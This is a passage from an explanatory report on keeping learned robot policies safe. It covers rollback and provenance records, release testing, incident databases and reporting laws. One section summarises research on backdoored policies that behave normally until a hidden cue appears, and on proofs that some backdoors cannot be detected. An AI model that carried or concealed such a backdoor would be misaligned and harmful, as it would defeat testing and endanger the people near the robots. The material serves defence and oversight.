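AgiBot's robots receive only the policy, and the critic stays on the central computer. If the supermarket fleet works the same way, restoring version 1 leaves behind a critic that gives high scores to shutting the door early. The next update would teach the robots the same habit again, perhaps within minutes. Recovery therefore has to include the training system:

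1. Stop training, and block new versions from reaching the robots.
2. Restore version 1 on every robot and confirm that each has loaded it.
3. Restore the critic and the other training networks from copies saved with version 1. If there are no copies, retrain them.
4. Remove batch B from the store, or have other people label it again.
5. Review batches C, D and E, which robots collected while running suspect versions.
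6. Train version 6 from version 1 with the data that passed the review, and test it with people near the doors.

The review in step 5 is easy to forget. Even if the labels in batch C follow the rules, the batch can still contain many runs in which the robot shut the door early and nobody happened to be there. Training on these runs would reinforce this behaviour. Human corrections and runs that involve no doors are probably still useful. Engineers also need to recalibrate any runtime monitor that used suspect runs as examples of normal behaviour.

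*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of updating and restoring robot skills, reports a small example of incomplete restoration. After the system restored an old skill, the stored score it used to judge new candidates could still be from a replaced version.

### When the robots have changed since the old version

Version 1 may have been safe in March but unsafe in September because the shop has new packaging, the gripper pads have worn down or a technician has replaced a camera. In simulations for *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), policies failed in 47% of runs on one set of tasks after the camera moved 3 centimetres and turned 3 degrees, and in 37% when the gripper's fingers had a tenth of their usual friction. The researchers chose these changes because they caused many failures, so ordinary wear may cause fewer, but a technician could easily move a camera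 that far.

Different hardware can be even worse. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) reports that a laboratory can download a policy, run it with the developers' own code on a task it was trained on, and still see almost no successes. The paper compares changes of arm, gripper, camera position and controller. Comparing wrist-camera images helped predict which changes would confuse a policy visually, but did not predict physical failures. Operators therefore need to test an old version on real robots, not only on images from them.

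In the manual page *Downgrading vs. Restoring System Backup*, the robot arm maker Universal Robots tells customers not to install software older than the robot itself. A fleet bought over several years may therefore have no single old version that suits every robot.

Continual training can also hide hardware faults. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that retraining on every deviation can teach a policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine. If a camera mount has slipped by a centimetre, the right response is to repair it. If the policy has instead learned to reach a centimetre to the left, it will start missing once the mount is repaired.

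### Records that make rollback possible

For each version, *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot training data, records:

- the hash of the weights and the version they came from;
- the exact, locked set of training data;
- the revision of the training code and its settings;
- links to later trials of that version.

Each recording needs its own history. A good forensic log already contains most of it, including the policy version. *Physical AI* also recommends keeping the verified outcome of each attempt, and an operator should also record who labelled it. In the supermarket example, engineers could then use the labeller's name to find every other recording that person had judged.

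The maker should sign each set of weights together with its lineage record, so that nobody without the signing key can swap the weights or alter the record unnoticed.

Old versions take up little storage. Saving a 6-gigabyte policy every hour for 90 days takes about 13 terabytes. AgiBot's live updates change only a part with about 300 million parameters, so storing just that part would take 1.3 terabytes. Operators should keep versions for longer than a fault could plausibly go unnoticed, and nobody should be able to overwrite the versions they have marked as known-good.

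### Testing each version and the one in reserve

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* compares two safeguards. With a release gate, a new skill has to perform within 10% of the current one over 30 test runs. With automatic rollback, every new skill goes into use, and the system restores the previous one if performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The gate rejected every faulty version the researchers planted, but they had made the faults large enough that rejection was almost certain. The result is therefore weak evidence that the gate would catch smaller faults. The paper recommends using a gate before rollback, because rollback happens only after the robots have used the bad version.

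Both safeguards can miss a slow decline. If each version performs 7% worse than the last, every one passes the gate. Each is also only 13.5% below the median of the previous three, so none triggers an automatic rollback. After five versions, performance has fallen by 30% (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70). Operators can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with the same frozen version.

Small differences in success rate take many runs to detect. The researchers who ran the 96-robot fleet tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had not contributed training data. The best phone-packaging policy succeeded 118 times, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 94% to 99.5%. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 98% to 95%, engineers would need about 460 runs of each version. At four minutes per run, that is about 31 robot-hours per version. A fleet can manage this once a week,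 but not after every 50 training steps. The practical solution is to let a small, supervised group of robots learn continually and to release only an occasional version to the rest.

The reserve version also needs regular tests on robots in their current condition, with the objects they handle now. An operator could run it for a few hours each week, and again after any change of camera, gripper or workplace. If it starts to fail, the operator can choose another reserve before an emergency.

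### How Boston Dynamics tests a walking policy

In March 2024, Boston Dynamics described a much slower release process in *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*. Its four-legged robot Spot had chosen its steps by comparing dozens of calculated plans in under a millisecond. The company added a learned policy for the part of step selection that was hard to program and kept its model-based controller for the rest.

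The policy trained on more than a million simulations with varied stairs, friction and rough ground. Engineers then tested it in increasingly difficult simulations, for example by making the floor more slippery until the robot could no longer cross it reliably. They checked that the policy improved in particular situations and did no worse in hundreds of others that the existing software already handled well.

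The policy next went to a group of Spots inside the company that walks more than 2,000 hours a week in total, on stairs, on various floors and in simulated weather. When engineers could reproduce a fall in simulation, they added it to the training or test scenarios. Customers received the policy after thousands of hours of simulated and real walking.

Boston Dynamics said the old controller averaged hundreds of hours between falls. If the average was 500 hours, the test group would average four falls a week with the old software and eight with a policy that fell twice as often. If engineers rejected any policy with eight or more falls in one week, they would catch the worse one only 55% of the time. If they tested for four weeks and rejected any policy with 24 or more falls, they would catch it about 94% of the time, with a 4% chance of rejecting a policy that is no worse than the old one.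 Weeks of testing are therefore reasonable even for a fault as obvious as falling over.

The post is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no fall rates for the new policy. The method would still suit other robots, but walking is easier to test than many jobs because a fall is unmistakable and simulators reproduce walking fairly well. For a job like packing a shoebox, someone has to decide whether the robot has done it properly.

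### Policies with hidden behaviour

These tests can catch a bad policy only if it misbehaves during testing, and someone who controls the training can make a policy behave normally until a particular cue appears. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied such policies in simulation. The policies completed between 93% and 99% of their tasks without the cue and none with it. In one of the two types studied, the hidden behaviour survived further training on clean data, so a fleet can't rely on routine retraining to remove it.

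Adding ordinary tests does not help if none of them contains the cue. Fu and colleagues' defence looks for signs of the cue in the network's internal activity and covers the suspicious part of the image. For one type of attack, it reduced the attack's average success rate from 100% to 7%. The defence is designed for small, local cues, and Fu and colleagues do not promise recovery from other kinds of cue or from an attacker who adapts to it.

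Detection also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor is a hidden way to change a network's output.

The broader result covers any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. It shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that is hidden from any efficient program that can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Such a program cannot find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The other result covers two simple kinds of network and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. In these networks, even someone who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor.

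Both results show that passing a test, or even a thorough inspection, cannot in general prove that a network has no backdoor. They do not prove that every robot policy could contain an undetectable one, and the stronger result has not been extended to networks like VLAs. In both, the attacker makes small, exact changes to the input. This is easier with a loan application, the paper's example, than with an object in front of a moving camera. Both also assume that the trainer is dishonest or that an intruder controls the trainer's systems.

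An attacker who can only tamper with the labels of training data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that a defender with full access to the network can work out such an attacker's hidden condition from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Experiments with language models supported this. But before an incident the defender may have no examples of the cue, so recordings of unexplained behaviour are especially valuable.

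### What still helps

Provenance records help even when no one can find the backdoor. If an operator learns that a supplier was compromised in May, the operator can use them to find every policy that used the supplier's data or weights after that date. The records have to include the model that the fleet's training started from. AgiBot's live updates leave the policy's vision and language network unchanged, so a backdoor hidden there would be in all sixteen robots and in every version since those updates began. Rolling back to any of those versions would not remove it.

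Independent limits on speed, force and distance from people reduce harm whatever its cause, as long as the policy cannot change them. But some harmful actions stay within these limits. A robot that makes juice could slowly and gently pour cleaning fluid into a drink, so its operator should also keep dangerous substances out of its reach.

Retraining from trusted data is the most thorough remedy, provided the starting weights are also trustworthy. Re-recording AgiBot's 336.6 hours of demonstrations is feasible, since it would take ten workstations about 34 hours each. Replacing the base model would be far harder. Few robot operators could train one themselves, so most would have to get one from a different supplier and repeat their own training from the beginning.

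The 2022 paper also suggests having an outside trainer prove that it ran the agreed procedure correctly. The proof must cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone is enough for the stronger result. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and the method works only if the customer can specify the whole procedure in advance.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. The methods depend on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure. It is unclear whether a task like packing shoes has such a structure, so for now a robot operator who suspects hidden behaviour should replace the policy instead of trying to clean it.

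## Incident databases and reporting duties: the Wuhan outage as an example

An operator that finds a dangerous fault in its fleet could protect other fleets by describing the fault to their operators. Public incident databases contain very few such descriptions that an engineer could use. Their entries on the Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026, when about 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic, are typical in lacking one.

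### Who writes the entries

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, held more than 1,200 incidents by November 2025 and takes submissions from developers, researchers and the public, according to VCU's *the ai incident database* (2025). Human editors prepare the entries. The database's entry on Wuhan, *Incident 1460*, has a short description, a date, the companies and people involved, and three press reports from soon after the outage. It therefore omits later events, including the licensing freeze that The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported at the end of April.

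An automated classifier labeled the entry with "AI" as the main cause and put the event under "lack of capability or robustness". These labels reflect how the press presented the outage. Baidu has never published a cause, and the fault may have been in a server or a network.

The database also suggests similar incidents by comparing the wording of entries. For the Wuhan outage, it suggests a fatal Uber crash, Uber cars running red lights and a Google car's collision with a bus. An engineer looking for other cases of a fleet stopping together would find none in this list.

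The OECD's monitor works without editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models pick out the events that involve harm or possible harm from AI, then use three articles on each event to write a title, summary and labels. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

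In OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan*, the model classified the outage as harm to critical infrastructure and listed object detection among the system's tasks. Driverless taxis detect objects, but no account of the outage suggests that object detection failed. That label could mislead an engineer who searches the monitor for perception failures.

The Machine Record is a register of incidents involving commercial robots, including driverless cars. It requires two independent sources for a case based on news reports, or one document from a regulator or court. Each case has a timeline, links to saved copies of its sources and a way for the company to reply. This design is better for following a case over months, as Wuhan would require, but the register still contains errors. In its entry *NHTSA opened a recall query*, on Waymo and school buses, the saved copy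 beside one news article has the address of an article about phone chargers. The entry also gives the day the regulator opened its query as the "date of incident", rather than the date a car passed a bus.

### What an engineer cannot learn from them

A US recall report is usually the most useful public document on a fleet failure, because the manufacturer has to write it. Waymo's school-bus filing identified the release that introduced the fault and gave the dates of the main decisions leading up to the recall.

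| | Incident database | OECD monitor | Robot register | US recall report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Editors, from submissions | Language models, from news | Register, from news and official records | The maker |
| Software version | No field | No field | No field | Affected releases |
| Exposure | No field | No field | No field | Number of vehicles, but not how often they met the hazard |
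| Cause | As the press presents it | As the model infers it | As the sources report it | The maker's account, sometimes incomplete |
| Remedy | No field | No field | Sometimes in the timeline | Description and dates |

Another operator needs the version to tell whether a fault came from a recent update, and the cause to know which of its own parts to check. The words "system failure" give neither. If Baidu's cars stopped because a security certificate expired, for example, a maker of warehouse robots could check the expiry dates of its own certificates the same day. If a server became overloaded, the maker would need to test its servers instead.

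Entries on other robots have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database's *Robotics* page includes a humanoid robot that kicked a boy during a show in Xinjiang in June 2026. The robot was "likely" a Unitree G1, and nobody has established why it kicked him. A fixed routine, a learned policy or a remote operator could have been controlling it, and each would need a different repair.

### Why counting entries gives no failure rate

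The databases do not collect exposure data, which is necessary for calculating any failure rate, and even the number of failures they record depends on what counts as one event.

The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists two incidents in which the company operated the cars: the Wuhan outage and a 2024 collision with a pedestrian. FintecDaily cites Baidu's figure of more than 240 million kilometres without a driver by mid-2026. That is about one incident per 120 million kilometres, or one per 2.4 million if each of the 100 stopped cars counts separately. Both figures leave out failures that did not reach the database, so neither is Baidu's failure rate.

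The database also groups "variants", which are incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first one reported. This keeps repeated stories from filling the list, but a fault that recurs hundreds of times can appear as one incident.

The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because it can record one event as several. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events. In August 2026, articles on China's draft road-safety law mentioned Wuhan, and the monitor created a second entry for the outage, which classifies the harm differently, as harm to communities. Two entries from May 2025 may also describe one event. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes a humanoid's violent movements during a test to badly tuned balancing software. OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) describes a robot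 that was hanging from a crane and "attempting to free itself". A reader who found only the factory entry would miss the likely cause and might conclude that the robot wanted to escape.

Some entries in the monitor involve no failure. OECD's *Baidu to Test Apollo Go Robotaxis in Europe Amid Global Expansion* (2025), for example, describes a planned launch with no reported harm.

Press coverage also determines which failures become entries. The AI Incident Database has 27 reports on the Google car's 2016 collision with a bus and three on the Wuhan outage. In November 2026, The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day* recorded a scrape in Japan that injured nobody and might have gone unnoticed if it had happened in the bus's second year.

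Suppose fleet A has 20 entries over 100 million kilometres, and fleet B has 5 entries over 5 million. A has four times as many entries, but B has five times as many per kilometre. If 80% of A's failures become public and 10% of B's do, the true totals are 25 and 50, and B's failure rate is 40 times A's.

Comparing two databases gives an estimate of the total number of incidents, but the estimate is probably too low. If one has 60 incidents, another has 50 and 30 appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is 60 × 50/30, or 100. This assumes that the databases find incidents independently. In practice both rely on the news, so an incident in one is more likely to be in the other, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

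The editors of the AI Incident Database ask readers to treat it as representative only of "public incidents". MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of the database's incidents, warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses shares of media coverage, which is a more defensible use of the data than estimating how often systems fail.

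### How a legal duty changes the count

Reporting duties fill some of these gaps but distort the count in another way, because companies that must report look worse than companies that don't have to. Waymo has many cases in The Machine Record partly because US law requires it to report crashes regardless of fault.

In The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*, an SUV ran into a Waymo that was slowing for a stop sign in Las Vegas. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a 2023 crash in which a fleeing driver hit a Waymo that had entered a junction on green. The Machine Record also reports that a Waymo in New Orleans hit a fire hydrant in September 2026 while a test driver was steering. The driver had just taken over from the automated system, so the crash may still be evidence about that system.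 But counting all three crashes as robot failures would overstate Waymo's failure rate.

NHTSA has collected these crash reports on automated driving since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Since a third amendment took effect in June 2025, a company has had five days to report a crash with serious consequences, such as a death, a trip to hospital, an injured pedestrian or an airbag deployment, if the driving system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Less serious crashes of driverless cars go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The form has a field for the software version, but companies have been able to keep it confidential. The day and the street names are also redacted in the public version of the Las Vegas report.

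The order covers only crashes. If the Wuhan outage had happened in Phoenix, Baidu would have had to report any collisions that met the order's criteria, but not the hundred stopped cars. It also would not have had to report cars that illegally passed school buses without hitting anything.

### Deadlines in the EU and Britain

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include death, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a likely link to the system, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause before it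 tells the authority. An operator that needs to roll back quickly should therefore preserve the faulty version and notify the authority at once.

This duty does not yet cover robots regulated as machinery. The original Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI that serves as a safety component in machinery and similar products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as 2 August 2028. Makers should check the text in force, because negotiators also discussed leaving machinery mostly to its own rules. The Act already leaves road vehicles and certified aircraft to their own rules.

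The term "safety component" could exclude many robots. If a learned policy moves a warehouse arm while a separate, hand-written controller keeps the arm away from people, the policy may not count as a safety component. The maker might then have no duty under Article 73 even if the policy makes the arm drop a box on someone.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine presents a risk to correct it and inform the authorities immediately. The regulation does not set up a public incident database, but it improves the evidence by requiring machines to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year.

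Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places duties on companies to supply safety information and provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. The details depend on further regulations, and the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

| Law | Deadline | Warehouse or household robots |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Five days, or monthly for lesser crashes | Neither |
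| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15, 10 or 2 days | Only if the AI is high-risk, and not before August 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Immediately, from 20 January 2027 | Warehouse robots; household robots depend on the type |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on further regulations | Neither |

More general laws cover some of the remaining accidents. US employers must report a work-related death within 8 hours and an amputation or hospital stay within 24 hours, whether or not a robot was involved. Companies that sell household robots in the US must report within 24 hours any information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard. In the EU, makers of consumer products must report serious accidents under the General Product Safety Regulation. None of these laws was written with learned policies in mind, and an injury report may omit which policy the robot was running.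 Attacks on a robot's software fall under the cyber-incident duties described earlier.

### Confidential reports of near misses

All these laws mainly concern harm or known risks. Aviation also collects accounts of events that nearly caused harm. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

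NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may phone them for details before removing anything that identifies them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person sent a report within ten days, but this does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA is a good recipient for the reports because it does not regulate airlines and cannot punish anyone.

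Near misses are valuable because they are much more frequent than injuries. Suppose a fault injures someone once in 10 million robot-hours and causes a near miss 100 times as often. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would average one injury every 1,000 days but one near miss every 10 days. If several operators pooled their reports, they could recognize the fault even sooner.

Companies have reasons to resist reporting. A report might reveal how a product works or where a fleet is expanding. It could also be used in a lawsuit as evidence that the company knew of a defect. Removing names offers less protection than in aviation, because so few companies run driverless taxis that a city and a date can be enough to identify one.

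Secrecy is the weaker objection to sharing incident reports, because another operator seldom needs the weights, the training data or the exact location. It needs to know, for example, that a robot treated a lost connection as a reason to stop immediately. Liability is harder to deal with, because a court could order the organization collecting the reports to disclose them even if it had promised confidentiality. Lawmakers would have to protect the reports from such orders while still letting injured people obtain the underlying logs.

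Companies might also use confidential reports to keep serious failures from the public. Cruise's briefings after its 2023 crash are a reason not to rely on a company's discretion. It would be sensible to copy aviation's limits on confidentiality as well as its protections. Near misses could be confidential, while injuries and fleet-wide failures would still require a report to a regulator and a public summary. Remote assistants and warehouse staff should be able to report directly, because they may see problems that their managers would prefer to keep quiet.

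Confidential reports would not produce failure rates either, since people choose what to send. Airlines also pool data from ordinary flights through a US programme called ASIAS, which makes it possible to measure how often an event occurs. Robot fleet operators already collect suitable telemetry, but before pooling it they would have to agree on definitions, such as how close an arm must come to a person before it counts as a near miss.

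### A minimum report

OECD's *AI Incidents* describes a common reporting framework for every kind of AI, but robot operators need more specific fields. The fields below are inferred from the cases in earlier sections, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them. The right-hand column gives the publicly available answers for Wuhan.

| Field | Wuhan outage |
|---|---|
| What the machines did, until they no longer endangered anyone | Partly known: they stopped in traffic, some for nearly two hours |
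| Machines affected, and machines running the same software | About 100 affected; the rest unknown |
| Versions of the policy, other software, map and server software, with installation dates | Unknown |
| Exposure, measured in opportunities to fail | Unknown |
| Conditions that trigger the fault, and whether engineers can reproduce it | Unknown |
| Whether a learned component was involved, and the evidence | Unknown |
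| Who noticed first, and how long containment took | Public calls to police from 8:57 p.m.; containment time unknown |
| Containment measures and any harm they caused | Service suspended across the city |
| Cause, with the operator's confidence in it | "System failure", preliminary |
| Remedy, and the test that showed it worked | Unknown |
| Suppliers or shared parts that other fleets may use | Unknown |

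The operator should send a first version within days and mark what it does not yet know, then correct it as the investigation proceeds. Waiting for a complete account would leave other fleets at risk. The operator can give exposure as a range, such as 10,000 to 30,000 encounters, if the exact number would reveal too much about its business. If the fault is also a security hole, the public version should leave out how to exploit it until a fix is available.

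The field for shared parts matters most for learned policies. Two robot makers may have trained their policies from the same base model, so a flaw in that model could affect otherwise unrelated fleets. If a report names only the robot's maker, the other maker would have no reason to check its own fleet.
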